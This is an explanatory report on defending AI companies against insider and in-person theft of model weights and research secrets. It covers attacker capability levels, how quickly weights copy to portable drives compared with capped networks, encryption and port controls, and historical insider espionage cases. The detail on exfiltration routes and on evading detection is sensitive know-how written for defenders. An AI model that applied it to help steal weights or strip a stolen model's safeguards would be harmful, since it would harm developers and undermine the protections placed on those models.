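# Insider and in-person theft of AI model weights and research secrets

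## What can be stolen from an AI company, and by whom

Companies that train leading AI models have two things that a rival firm or a foreign government would want. One is the finished model, stored as a very large file of numbers called the weights. The other is the knowledge of how to make such models, usually called algorithmic insights, which is held in code, documents and employees' heads. Hackers can try to steal both remotely, while insider and in-person theft relies on people and physical presence. An employee might copy files, for example, or someone might carry a drive out of the building in a bag or hide a recorder. A stranger at a conference might befriend staff to get information, and a job applicant might be secretly working for someone else.

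### Weights and insights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using huge amounts of data until the model's output is good, so the finished file of weights contains, in effect, everything the developer paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) at hundreds of millions of dollars.

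Running a stolen model costs far less than making one. The US research organisation RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the computing needed to generate about 750 words cost less than half a cent. Prices have changed since, but the gap remains. Besides hardware, a thief needs the model's architecture, which is how the network is arranged before training. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thought an attacker might work it out from the structure of the file. The thief needs no research team, and the developer can't monitor what happens next. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that anyone with a stolen file could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version.

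Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. For someone who could use an open model instead, stealing a closed one would gain roughly that lead, and the gain shrinks as open models catch up.

Algorithmic insights are a looser category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers better ways to train a model, refine it after the main training run, run it faster and get better answers from it. It excludes the weights themselves, raw data and anything already public. These insights matter because, in language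 models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

Some insights are too large to memorize, such as a custom training pipeline that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The organizers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

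Research secrets are much smaller than weights, which for leading models already ran to terabytes in 2024. Anyone with the right hardware can use stolen weights at once, whereas a training method is useful only when someone trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. But the same method can be used to train many later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A thief who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

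The need for resources to use a stolen idea gives a company only limited protection. A thief without a data centre can sell the idea to someone who has one, and a small team can afford to apply some techniques for refining or running a model to one it downloaded for free. Weights and research secrets also overlap, since the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

A competitor can also imitate a model without touching its files, typically by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). This may be stealing, as the headline called it, but it requires no insider and nobody in the building, and it produces an imitation rather than the original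 file. The defences against it therefore differ from those against insider and in-person theft.

### How the material gets out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of getting at insights. Seven are forms of human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, and nine involve unauthorised physical access. Six of the 44 are additions specific to insights, and five of these concern what people see, hear or tell: elicitation, former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the premises, and surveillance from outside. These additions make sense because, unlike a weights file, an insight can be passed on in words.

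Hardware is the most direct means of theft. A large enough portable drive, laptop or disk pulled from a server can hold code, documents or weights. Cameras and microphones capture far less, but a photographed screen or a recorded meeting may contain a whole idea. OpenAI says that an employee, since arrested, planted a hidden recorder in its offices (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’*).

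Other channels need no equipment. Elicitation means drawing out sensitive information in ordinary conversation without revealing the aim, so the person talking may never realise it happened. Recruitment means turning an employee into a knowing source, or hiring them away along with what they know. Payment is the most obvious inducement, but RAND also lists extortion and seduction. In candidate placement, an outsider gets their own person hired instead of recruiting an existing employee.

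Real operations combine these methods. A stranger may begin with elicitation over dinner and later offer the employee money, and an employee who accepts may then copy files onto a portable drive.

An employee may also email the files to a private account or upload them to personal cloud storage. This is still insider theft, even though no object leaves the building. The company gave the employee access, so defences designed to keep strangers out have nothing to detect when the employee opens the files. Protection depends on how much each person can reach, whether anyone else must approve a large copy, and whether anyone notices it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise treat an insider with legitimate access who passes insights to an unauthorised party as acting without authorisation. Conversely, an outsider with a stolen password looks like an employee to the computer system, but vetting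 and interviewing staff would not have identified them.

### Kinds of insider

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's premises, systems or information. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, outside model evaluators, and cloud provider staff who can access the machines that store the weights.

A volunteer decides alone to steal, out of greed, grievance or conviction, and may look for a buyer only afterwards. A recruited insider is an ordinary employee until someone approaches them. A coerced insider acts under threat, for instance of exposure or of harm to relatives, and may very much want to be caught early. A planted insider takes the job to steal. Careless insiders mean no harm but talk too freely or leave a screen open on a train. Departing employees take files, or only what they remember, to a new employer or a start-up of their own.

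One person can fit several of these descriptions, and people move between them, but the distinctions matter because each kind calls for a different defence. A background check at hiring might catch a planted applicant but is very unlikely to catch an engineer who turns three years later. Monitoring file transfers may catch a volunteer who copies files to a drive, but it will miss a careless researcher who talks about work at a bar. Departing employees are hard to defend against because moving between companies is normal in the industry, and they keep what they remember.

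### How capable the attacker is

RAND sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same scale for insights. Each level describes a single operation with a maximum budget.

| Level | Who | Staff and time | Budget up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
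| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Insiders | Far less money and expertise than a syndicate | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive resources |
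| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

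The most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that these states prioritize most.

RAND puts a lone disgruntled researcher at the same level as a ten-person criminal crew with a million dollars because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The researcher's access makes up for having less money, since a senior researcher may already be able to open files that the crew would spend months trying to reach.

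The grouping is convenient for planning, and RAND based a matching set of security levels on it, but it is easy to misread. OC3 describes an insider who acts with few resources. An employee recruited or planted by a foreign intelligence service is part of that service's operation and, on a natural reading of the definitions, belongs at OC4 or OC5, where the staff includes people experienced in human intelligence and physical operations. A company that has prepared for the OC3 insider has therefore prepared for the volunteer and the departing employee, but it may have done much less about someone with professional handlers.

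### Two federal crimes

US prosecutors have two main charges for this conduct, trade secret theft and economic espionage, both from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both cover knowingly taking, copying or passing on a trade secret without permission. Trade secret theft also requires intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that the owner will be worse off. Economic espionage instead requires intent or knowledge that the act will benefit a foreign government or its agent.

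Copying the same folder can support either charge, depending on whom the thief meant to help and what prosecutors can prove about that intent. Both crimes require the person to act knowingly, so an employee who reveals secrets only through careless talk has committed neither.

### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". RAND had already counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as theft. That distinction matters little for insider security, because a person with authorised access who posts the file without permission has exfiltrated it, whether or not anyone profits.

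A year later, the statement needs a qualification. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two intrusions in October 2026. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, lists unfinished model weights among the material the intruders accessed. The accounts differ on timing. Claims Journal ties the incomplete models to the intrusion in early October, while 杨 places the wider loss of customer data later that month, after attackers broke into an outside cloud provider.

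Neither account points to an insider. Investigators attributed the first intrusion to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The intruders got in with internal Fireworks credentials and, according to 杨, were after access tokens they could resell, so the weights may have been incidental. Access also doesn't prove that anyone copied a usable model. The sentence from December 2025 therefore still appears to hold in December 2026 for the finished weights of a leading developer.

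That may not be very reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a company with poor logs may never learn that it was copied.

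## How much a person could carry out: the arithmetic of physical media

The size of a weights file is the number of weights, also called parameters, times the space each one takes. In a common format each parameter takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes. Engineers can shrink the file by rounding the parameters more coarsely, which is called quantization. The same model takes 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

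Leading developers rarely publish parameter counts, so sizes for current models are mostly guesses. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each for a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, which comes to 3.6 terabytes.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work decently at 4 bits per weight, so RAND advised companies to plan for someone who copies only that much, whatever precision the company itself uses. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for any given word, and RAND thought that a quarter of such a model might already provide dangerous capabilities. It recommended assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. Under that assumption, a company would treat the loss of 200 gigabytes of the 2-terabyte model as the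 loss of the whole model.

### Drives and copying times

All of these files fit on drives small enough to carry in a pocket. StorageReview's *Best External SSDs in 2026* (2026), a ranking based on lab tests, includes an 8-terabyte drive that weighs 42 grams, is roughly the size of a credit card and could hold four copies of the 2-terabyte model. The same page lists a flash drive that weighs 3 grams, is less than 2 centimetres long and comes in sizes up to 1 terabyte, more than enough for the 4-bit version.

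Larger models change this only a little. At ten trillion parameters, the 16-bit file would be 20 terabytes, too big for the slim $1,699, 16-terabyte drive that Jacobi reviewed for Macworld (*VECTOTECH RAPID 16TB USB SSD*, 2026). But the 4-bit version would be 5 terabytes and still fit on the credit-card-sized drive. Portable storage is growing too. Tom's Hardware's *External SSDs* page lists a controller chip that supports external drives of up to 32 terabytes.

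Copying time is file size divided by transfer speed. The table compares a drive that writes 1 gigabyte per second with a network connection that the company has capped at 1 megabyte per second, a thousand times slower.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | File size | Onto a drive at 1 GB/s | Through a 1 MB/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
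| 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| 10 trillion | 16 | 20 TB | 5.6 hours | 231 days |
| 10 trillion | 4 | 5 TB | 1.4 hours | 58 days |

Actual drives can be faster or slower than this. One that StorageReview tested wrote a full 2 terabytes at about 1.8 gigabytes per second, which takes 19 minutes. Another started at more than twice that speed but slowed to 540 megabytes per second or less after about 150 gigabytes, so 2 terabytes would take an hour or more. The slowest drive heated up to 75°C and dropped to about 80 megabytes per second, at which 2 terabytes takes seven hours, still less than a working day. The server's storage, its port and any network in between can also slow the copy.

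### Why capping outbound traffic makes drives more attractive

The size of the weights helps defenders on a network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic argument that if no more than 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that, however they broke in. The limit works even against an attacker who has taken over every computer inside, provided the attacker can't change it.

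Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced caps of this kind in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as preliminary and experimental. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits until a thief would have great difficulty moving the weights out before someone noticed, even if the company's systems were badly compromised. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection.

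Slowing a transfer down helps mainly if someone is watching. If monitoring has a 5% chance each day of catching a theft in progress, a 23-day transfer would finish undetected about 30% of the time. With a daily chance of 0.1%, the figure Brown and colleagues used in their model of network theft, it would finish undetected about 98% of the time.

RAND suggested limits much tighter than 1 megabyte per second for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. One option was an interface that returns at most 400 kilobytes per hour. Copying out even the half-terabyte version would then take more than 140 years. Another was a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 researchers. If all 50 conspired and used their whole quotas, they would need ten months to take the same version.

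Limits like these are harder to apply to a public service, because its purpose is to send data out. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, and they assume 100 million daily users. Together those users would receive 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. A cap on the total would be useless, so the company has to cap individual servers or check that the outgoing data consists of answers to users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought companies could adopt them with little harm to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Rinberg and colleagues offer a partial solution. Text compresses far better than weights generally do, so a company that compresses its model's answers before sending them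 can set a lower cap for the same number of users.

A cap on network transfers does not slow down copying to a drive. On an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second (1.25 gigabytes per second), the 2-terabyte file takes 27 minutes, so a thief who has broken in remotely has no reason to involve anyone on site. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, the drive is a thousand times faster than the network, and with RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes per hour it is about nine million times faster. A cap therefore gives an attacker more reason to recruit someone who can reach the machine. Defenders also have less time to react to a drive copy than to a capped transfer. An alert that someone reads the next morning may stop a 23-day transfer at 1 megabyte per second, but it will be too late to stop a half-hour copy to a drive.

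Network caps are still useful. Someone who carries out a drive has to be there in person, may appear on camera and can be arrested, whereas a hacker may be in another country. These risks probably deter many thieves. But a company that tightens its network limits and does nothing about drives shifts the risk of theft to its staff and buildings.

How much an employee can carry out depends largely on where the company puts the cap. If it applies only to the connection between the company and the internet, an employee may be able to pull the weights to an office computer at full speed and copy them to a drive there. RAND's stricter designs also limit traffic between the data centre and the company's own offices, so the weights reach the office computer no faster than the cap allows, however fast the drive is. Only people who can get to the servers themselves, such as data-centre technicians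 and a cloud provider's staff, could then copy the weights faster.

Under RAND's strictest design, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network in any form, including drives and paper, and several people must approve each removal. The media must hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, or 20 gigabytes for the 2-terabyte model. RAND suggested optical discs.

Brown and colleagues found that compression can shrink the file a thief has to move, though their threat model excludes physical insiders. Someone with a drive would gain little from compression because the uncompressed file already fits. Compression is a reason to leave a wide margin when setting limits on network transfers.

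### Encryption and who holds the keys

The copying times above assume that the person can already open a readable copy and plug a storage device into the machine that holds it. Most defences against physical theft are meant to block one of those two steps.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short string of numbers, can restore it. RAND recommended keys of at least 256 bits for stored weights. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around 10^51 years on average to find the right one. Someone who steals an encrypted disk from a server therefore has 2 terabytes of unreadable data, unless they also get the key or the company set up the encryption incorrectly.

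A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so a person could copy it onto a slip of paper, and no cap on traffic would stop it from leaving. Encryption therefore means guarding a very small file instead of a very large one. The key is easier to lock up because hardly anyone needs to see it. RAND recommended a key management system, which stores keys in protected form and releases them only to users or programs that have proved their identity. For the strictest setups, it added that there should be no backup way to recover a key, so that nobody can talk their way into using one. Without a backup, anyone who loses the key also loses access to the data.

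A stolen encrypted drive also remains a risk for as long as the key exists. If the key leaks two years later, the thief can read the drive then. Changing the key on the company's own copies does not protect the stolen one.

Encryption in storage does little against people whose work requires them to read the weights, because the system decrypts the file for them. Protection against these people depends on whether the system lets them read the whole file or only use it. RAND favoured interfaces that let researchers run and adjust a model without reading its weights directly. It acknowledged that much existing work doesn't fit this approach. For example, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, needs full access to the weights.

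### Copies and ports

Every additional copy gives thieves another target, and the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy. A company may have weights on training machines, research servers and the many machines that answer users' questions. RAND advised keeping them off laptops and storing them in a few centrally managed places, with several people, including a senior executive, approving any new full copy. But serving millions of people takes a lot of hardware, which limits how far a company can reduce the number of copies. Companies often split a large model across several chips or machines, so a single stolen disk may contain only part of it. This offers some protection, but not much, given RAND's warning about quarter-models.

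Port-control software can block any USB device that the company hasn't approved. RAND preferred this to a written rule because it doesn't depend on people obeying. A determined administrator might be able to turn the setting off, so for more sensitive machines RAND recommended removing the ports or filling them with epoxy, and taking out wireless hardware too.

The company can also keep drives away from the machines. RAND described an isolated room where engineers work freely with the weights on computers without outside connections, and where nobody may bring electronic storage in or out. It warned that this rule could get harder to enforce as people carry more digital technology. A bag search could easily miss a 3-gram drive. Blocking the ports is more dependable than trying to find every small device, although a guard at the door may still catch someone carrying out a whole disk from a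 server.

### Protecting weights during use

Ordinary chips can't compute with encrypted weights, so a machine has to decrypt them into its memory to run the model. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, could copy them from there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose contents the rest of the machine can't read, even on an administrator's command.

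RAND set out what a sealed environment would need to protect model weights. It must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. It must also run only code that reviewers have checked and signed in advance, and that code may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. An administrator could still switch off or steal the machine, but would not have a readable copy of the weights. The protection would depend more on the people who review and sign the code, since a malicious change they approved could undo it.

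The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step. In mid-2024, though, the technology wasn't ready for production use on GPUs, the chips that run most large models, and the GPU versions then available lacked protection against physical attacks. That is a serious limitation when the suspected thief may have physical access to the machine. For the highest level of protection, RAND proposed keeping the weights permanently inside tamper-proof devices that can run and adjust a model but can't output its weights, though it knew of no existing implementation.

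### Research secrets are too small to cap

A ten-page research memo takes up about 30 kilobytes as plain text, so the 2-terabyte model is 67 million times larger. Sending the memo takes a thirtieth of a second at 1 megabyte per second, and less than five minutes even at RAND's 400 kilobytes per hour. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is 2 megabytes and takes two seconds to send at the faster rate. Any data limit that lets staff send email would also let them send the memo and the code.

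RAND's isolated room relies on the assumption that people can't take much out in their memory or on paper. That clearly holds for weights, because half a terabyte printed at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 160 million pages. But the assumption fails for a training method that can be explained in a sentence, since someone could memorize it and a search at the exit would find nothing.

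Encryption and port control still help with research documents and code. They make it harder to take the complete pipeline, which a rival might need months to rebuild from a description. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider insights harder to protect than weights, though not impossible, because a company can't gather them all into one file and guard it. For the shortest insights, the main thing a company can control is how many people learn them.

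## Espionage histories: how insiders took secrets out

Governments have been guarding secrets for much longer than AI companies have, and some of their failures are well documented. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union designs from the American atomic bomb project. A. Q. Khan took plans for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden copied huge numbers of files from classified American networks. The Fuchs, Hall and Khan cases are more useful for understanding the theft of research secrets, while the Manning and Snowden cases show how someone might get a large digital file out of a guarded building.

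### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, designed them at its laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. One of the laboratory's main achievements was the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. The amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density cuts the amount to a quarter. Turning this easily explained principle into a working bomb took many of the best physicists in the world.

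Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, earned a doctorate in physics and joined the British bomb programme in 1941. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the British security service's own history of the case, he offered his help to the Soviets late that year. He met an agent regularly in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and handed her secret documents. In 1943 Britain sent him to join the Manhattan Project, where he developed many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first bombs. He passed information to a courier, Harry Gold, at meetings in New York and Santa Fe. Much of what Fuchs gave away was his own work, so he didn't have to break into anything.

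Hall was the youngest physicist on the project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. He passed on the implosion design and information about separating uranium isotopes. A college friend, Saville Sax, carried some of his material.

Fuchs and Hall both acted mainly from conviction. Fuchs thought the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb, and Hall feared that an American monopoly on it would leave the Soviet Union open to blackmail. A later head of MI5 called Fuchs's motives "relatively speaking pure". Fuchs accepted some money, but told his courier that he took it to prove his loyalty. Soviet intelligence liked to pay even willing spies because payment made it harder for them to stop or confess.

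Fuchs also seems to have planned at first to reveal less than he did. In an extract from his confession, published by The National Archives as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he recalled that he at first meant only to tell the Soviets that work on the bomb was under way. Hall claimed much the same fifty years later, though notes from Soviet archives suggest that he wanted the Soviets to keep up with the experiments from the start.

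The authorities had some reason to look harder at Fuchs. After he returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the atomic research centre, MI5 reviewed his record, including pre-war allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. The Americans had relied on British assurances about the visiting scientists. They also found it hard to be selective, because the project needed top physicists and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and got on badly. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, told Congress after the war that its security had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty.

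Poor Soviet code practice exposed Fuchs. It allowed American codebreakers, in a project called Venona, to read some of Moscow's messages, including reports of his meetings with Gold. Investigators had identified him by 1949, about eight years after he first offered to help the Soviets, but they had no case they could take to court because using the decrypted messages would have revealed Venona. MI5 opened his mail and listened to his calls for months without finding anything. An interrogator then spent several more months winning his trust, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. According to the National Archives, his conviction rested solely on that confession. He received the maximum sentence of 14 years.

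The same decrypted messages identified Hall, but he didn't confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government let him go rather than reveal its source. The public learned about him only in 1995, when the United States declassified the messages. In Britain, the Fuchs case led to "positive vetting" of people in atomic work, which meant investigating a person's life instead of only checking files for damaging information.

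The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki (Fortune, 2023). Moscow had received the implosion design from two spies, which made it less likely that the plans were an American trick. This mattered to the Soviet project's leaders, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. In total, spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, much of it ordinary engineering.

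Historians disagree about how much time this saved. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which puts the saving at two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), pointed out that Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent. He left open whether the intelligence saved any time, though he thought it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation. The American government also published an official technical history of the project days after Hiroshima, which showed Soviet engineers which approaches had worked. The spies filled in what it left out, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.

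### Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm called FDO. The firm was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. The same machines can produce material for a bomb, but Khan's work was civilian, the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons, and security around the work was fairly lax.

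Khan had only a limited clearance, but in late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate German designs for its more advanced centrifuges. He spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo with some of the most sensitive documents in the programme. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan, motivated at least at first by nationalism, had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.

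A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, later said he had seen classified drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who told him to keep quiet. By autumn 1975 the Dutch authorities were suspicious enough that FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. That December he left for Pakistan on holiday and didn't come back. He took designs with him and, just as usefully, knew which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan used the technology to enrich uranium for its weapons, and Khan's network later sold it to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

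The wider public learned of Khan's theft in 1979 from a German television report. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 for trying to get more secrets by letter, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. Since the designs had already been stolen, governments turned to controlling the hardware. In 1984 a group of nuclear supplier countries added detailed lists of centrifuge parts to their export rules.

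### Manning and the discs

Manning was a junior Army intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, prepared for her court-martial, Manning (2013) described having unlimited access to the military's databases of reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The databases were on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for secret information. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, two Pentagon officials, Takai and Ferguson (2011), told the Senate that the network had between 400,000 and 500,000 users within the department. Access was deliberately broad because the government had pushed agencies to share more after the attacks of September 2001. Much of the data had few or no access controls.

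Around New Year 2010, Manning saved the war reports to a rewritable CD. By her account, it was a backup because the computers kept crashing, and she kept the labelled disc in the open. On 8 January she carried it out in a uniform pocket, copied the files to her own laptop and later put the disc back. In early February she sent the reports to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Over the next few months she also sent it a video of a helicopter attack, 700 assessments of detainees at Guantánamo and some diplomatic cables. According to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, available on FindLaw, she downloaded about 250,000 cables in all.

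Manning said she wanted to start a public debate about the wars and had tried the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* first. As a defendant, she had good reason to say this, but she had written much the same to an online acquaintance, Adrian Lamo, before her arrest. She told him she could have sold the files to Russia or China but hadn't, because the information belonged in the public domain.

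Manning's unit had plenty of warning that something was wrong, though not that she would leak. O'Brien (2012), in *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6*, collected press reports and testimony about the Army's investigation. Unnamed officials said that Manning had thrown chairs and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers, and that both her direct supervisor and a mental health specialist had advised against sending her to Iraq. The unit was short of analysts and sent her anyway. The supervisor said he had raised her problems every month without result. Such behaviour doesn't predict a leak very well, since most soldiers who lose their temper never leak anything, but it was a good reason to supervise her more closely or reconsider her access.

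Physical security was also poor. Soldiers routinely carried discs of music and films in and out of the secure area, so Manning's disc attracted no attention. Officials told reporters that her supervisors had not followed the procedures for securing the room. Lamo reported her on 25 May 2010, four and a half months after the disc left the building. The Army later took action against 15 people. Manning received a 35-year sentence, which President Obama commuted in 2017.

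The department had already shut off thumb drives but had not restricted CDs, according to emptywheel's blog post *One Year After Collateral Murder Release*. It had promised restrictions on removable media in 2008 because a thumb drive had introduced malicious software, which is a different problem from someone taking data out.

By March 2011, the department had disabled copying to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines, according to Takai and Ferguson. The exceptions had strict controls, such as designated stations where two people had to be involved. The department also planned to give users smart cards that would tie each request for data to a person. Access controls could keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that an intelligence analyst, as Manning had been, would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

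Later in 2011, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Homeland Security Today reported that government auditors found that the Defense Department had a mixed record on the reforms. The reforms didn't end such leaks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *After Intel Leak, Pentagon Launches Security Review* covers another leak, by a service member in 2023.

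### Snowden and the lessons not applied

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Defense Department. Snowden began copying its files in bulk in July 2012, sixteen months after Takai and Ferguson testified.

Snowden worked in Hawaii as a systems administrator for a contractor. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the most detailed official account, estimates that he took about 1.5 million documents. He used his administrator's powers to search colleagues' files, obtained some colleagues' login details and collected documents with ordinary download tools that were on the network for legitimate reasons. None of this took advanced computer skills. He then moved the files to removable media. His job involved transferring large amounts of data between servers, so the volume set off no alarms. A fellow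 administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but Snowden had a work-related explanation.

Several checks could have raised questions about Snowden. He had worked for the CIA, where a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about half a year. When he moved to an NSA contractor in 2009, the NSA checked the shared clearance database before an entry about him was added. The CIA refused him access the following year because of that entry. A routine reinvestigation in 2011 found nothing negative, but the investigators never confirmed his CIA employment or spoke to his supervisors there, and their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend. Before the Hawaii job, Snowden passed a polygraph, or lie-detector test, after an inconclusive first attempt.

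His motive is disputed. Snowden said he acted to expose unlawful surveillance, and that his breaking point came in March 2013, when the director of national intelligence gave misleading testimony to Congress. The committee objected that the mass downloads began eight months before that testimony, a few weeks after managers reprimanded him over an email argument. It called him "a serial exaggerator and fabricator". The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently rejected these conclusions.

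Snowden started before the testimony, so it can't be why he started. But the dates don't prove that an argument about software updates was the reason, and one former co-worker remembered him complaining about government surveillance years before. The committee's staff never interviewed Snowden, and they learned what his co-workers and supervisors had said from officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The review is therefore more reliable on access and security failures, which the committee could check against agency records, than on Snowden's motives.

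Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, telling his employer that he needed medical leave. His employer started looking for him only two days before the first newspaper story, which appeared on 5 June, eleven months after the mass downloads began. He revealed himself as the source on 9 June.

The committee thought fairly simple measures would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss. These included disabling removable media for staff who didn't need them and requiring two people for transfers to such media. The Pentagon had adopted both on SIPRNet after Manning's leaks. The NSA put two-person control on its list of reforms after Snowden left. A year after the first news story, it had not finished some of the simpler items, and four remained open in August 2016.

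### What the cases have in common

Monitoring of staff or networks didn't identify any of the five.

| Insider | First known act | Came to light | Delay | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Late 1941 | 1949 | About 8 years | Decrypted Soviet messages |
| Hall | 1944 | About 1950; publicly in 1995 | About 6 years; 51 for the public | Decrypted Soviet messages |
| Khan | 1974 | 1975; publicly in 1979 | About 1 year; 5 for the public | Suspicions in the Netherlands, then journalists |
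| Manning | January 2010 | May 2010 | 4½ months | An acquaintance reported her |
| Snowden | July 2012 | June 2013 | 11 months | He went public |

Manning and Snowden gave their files to people who would publish them, which made discovery inevitable, so the shorter delays in their cases are weak evidence that detection has improved. If either had secretly sold the files to a foreign government, the theft might have gone unnoticed for years. An AI company should expect a thief who wants to use the stolen material to act more like Fuchs and keep the theft secret.

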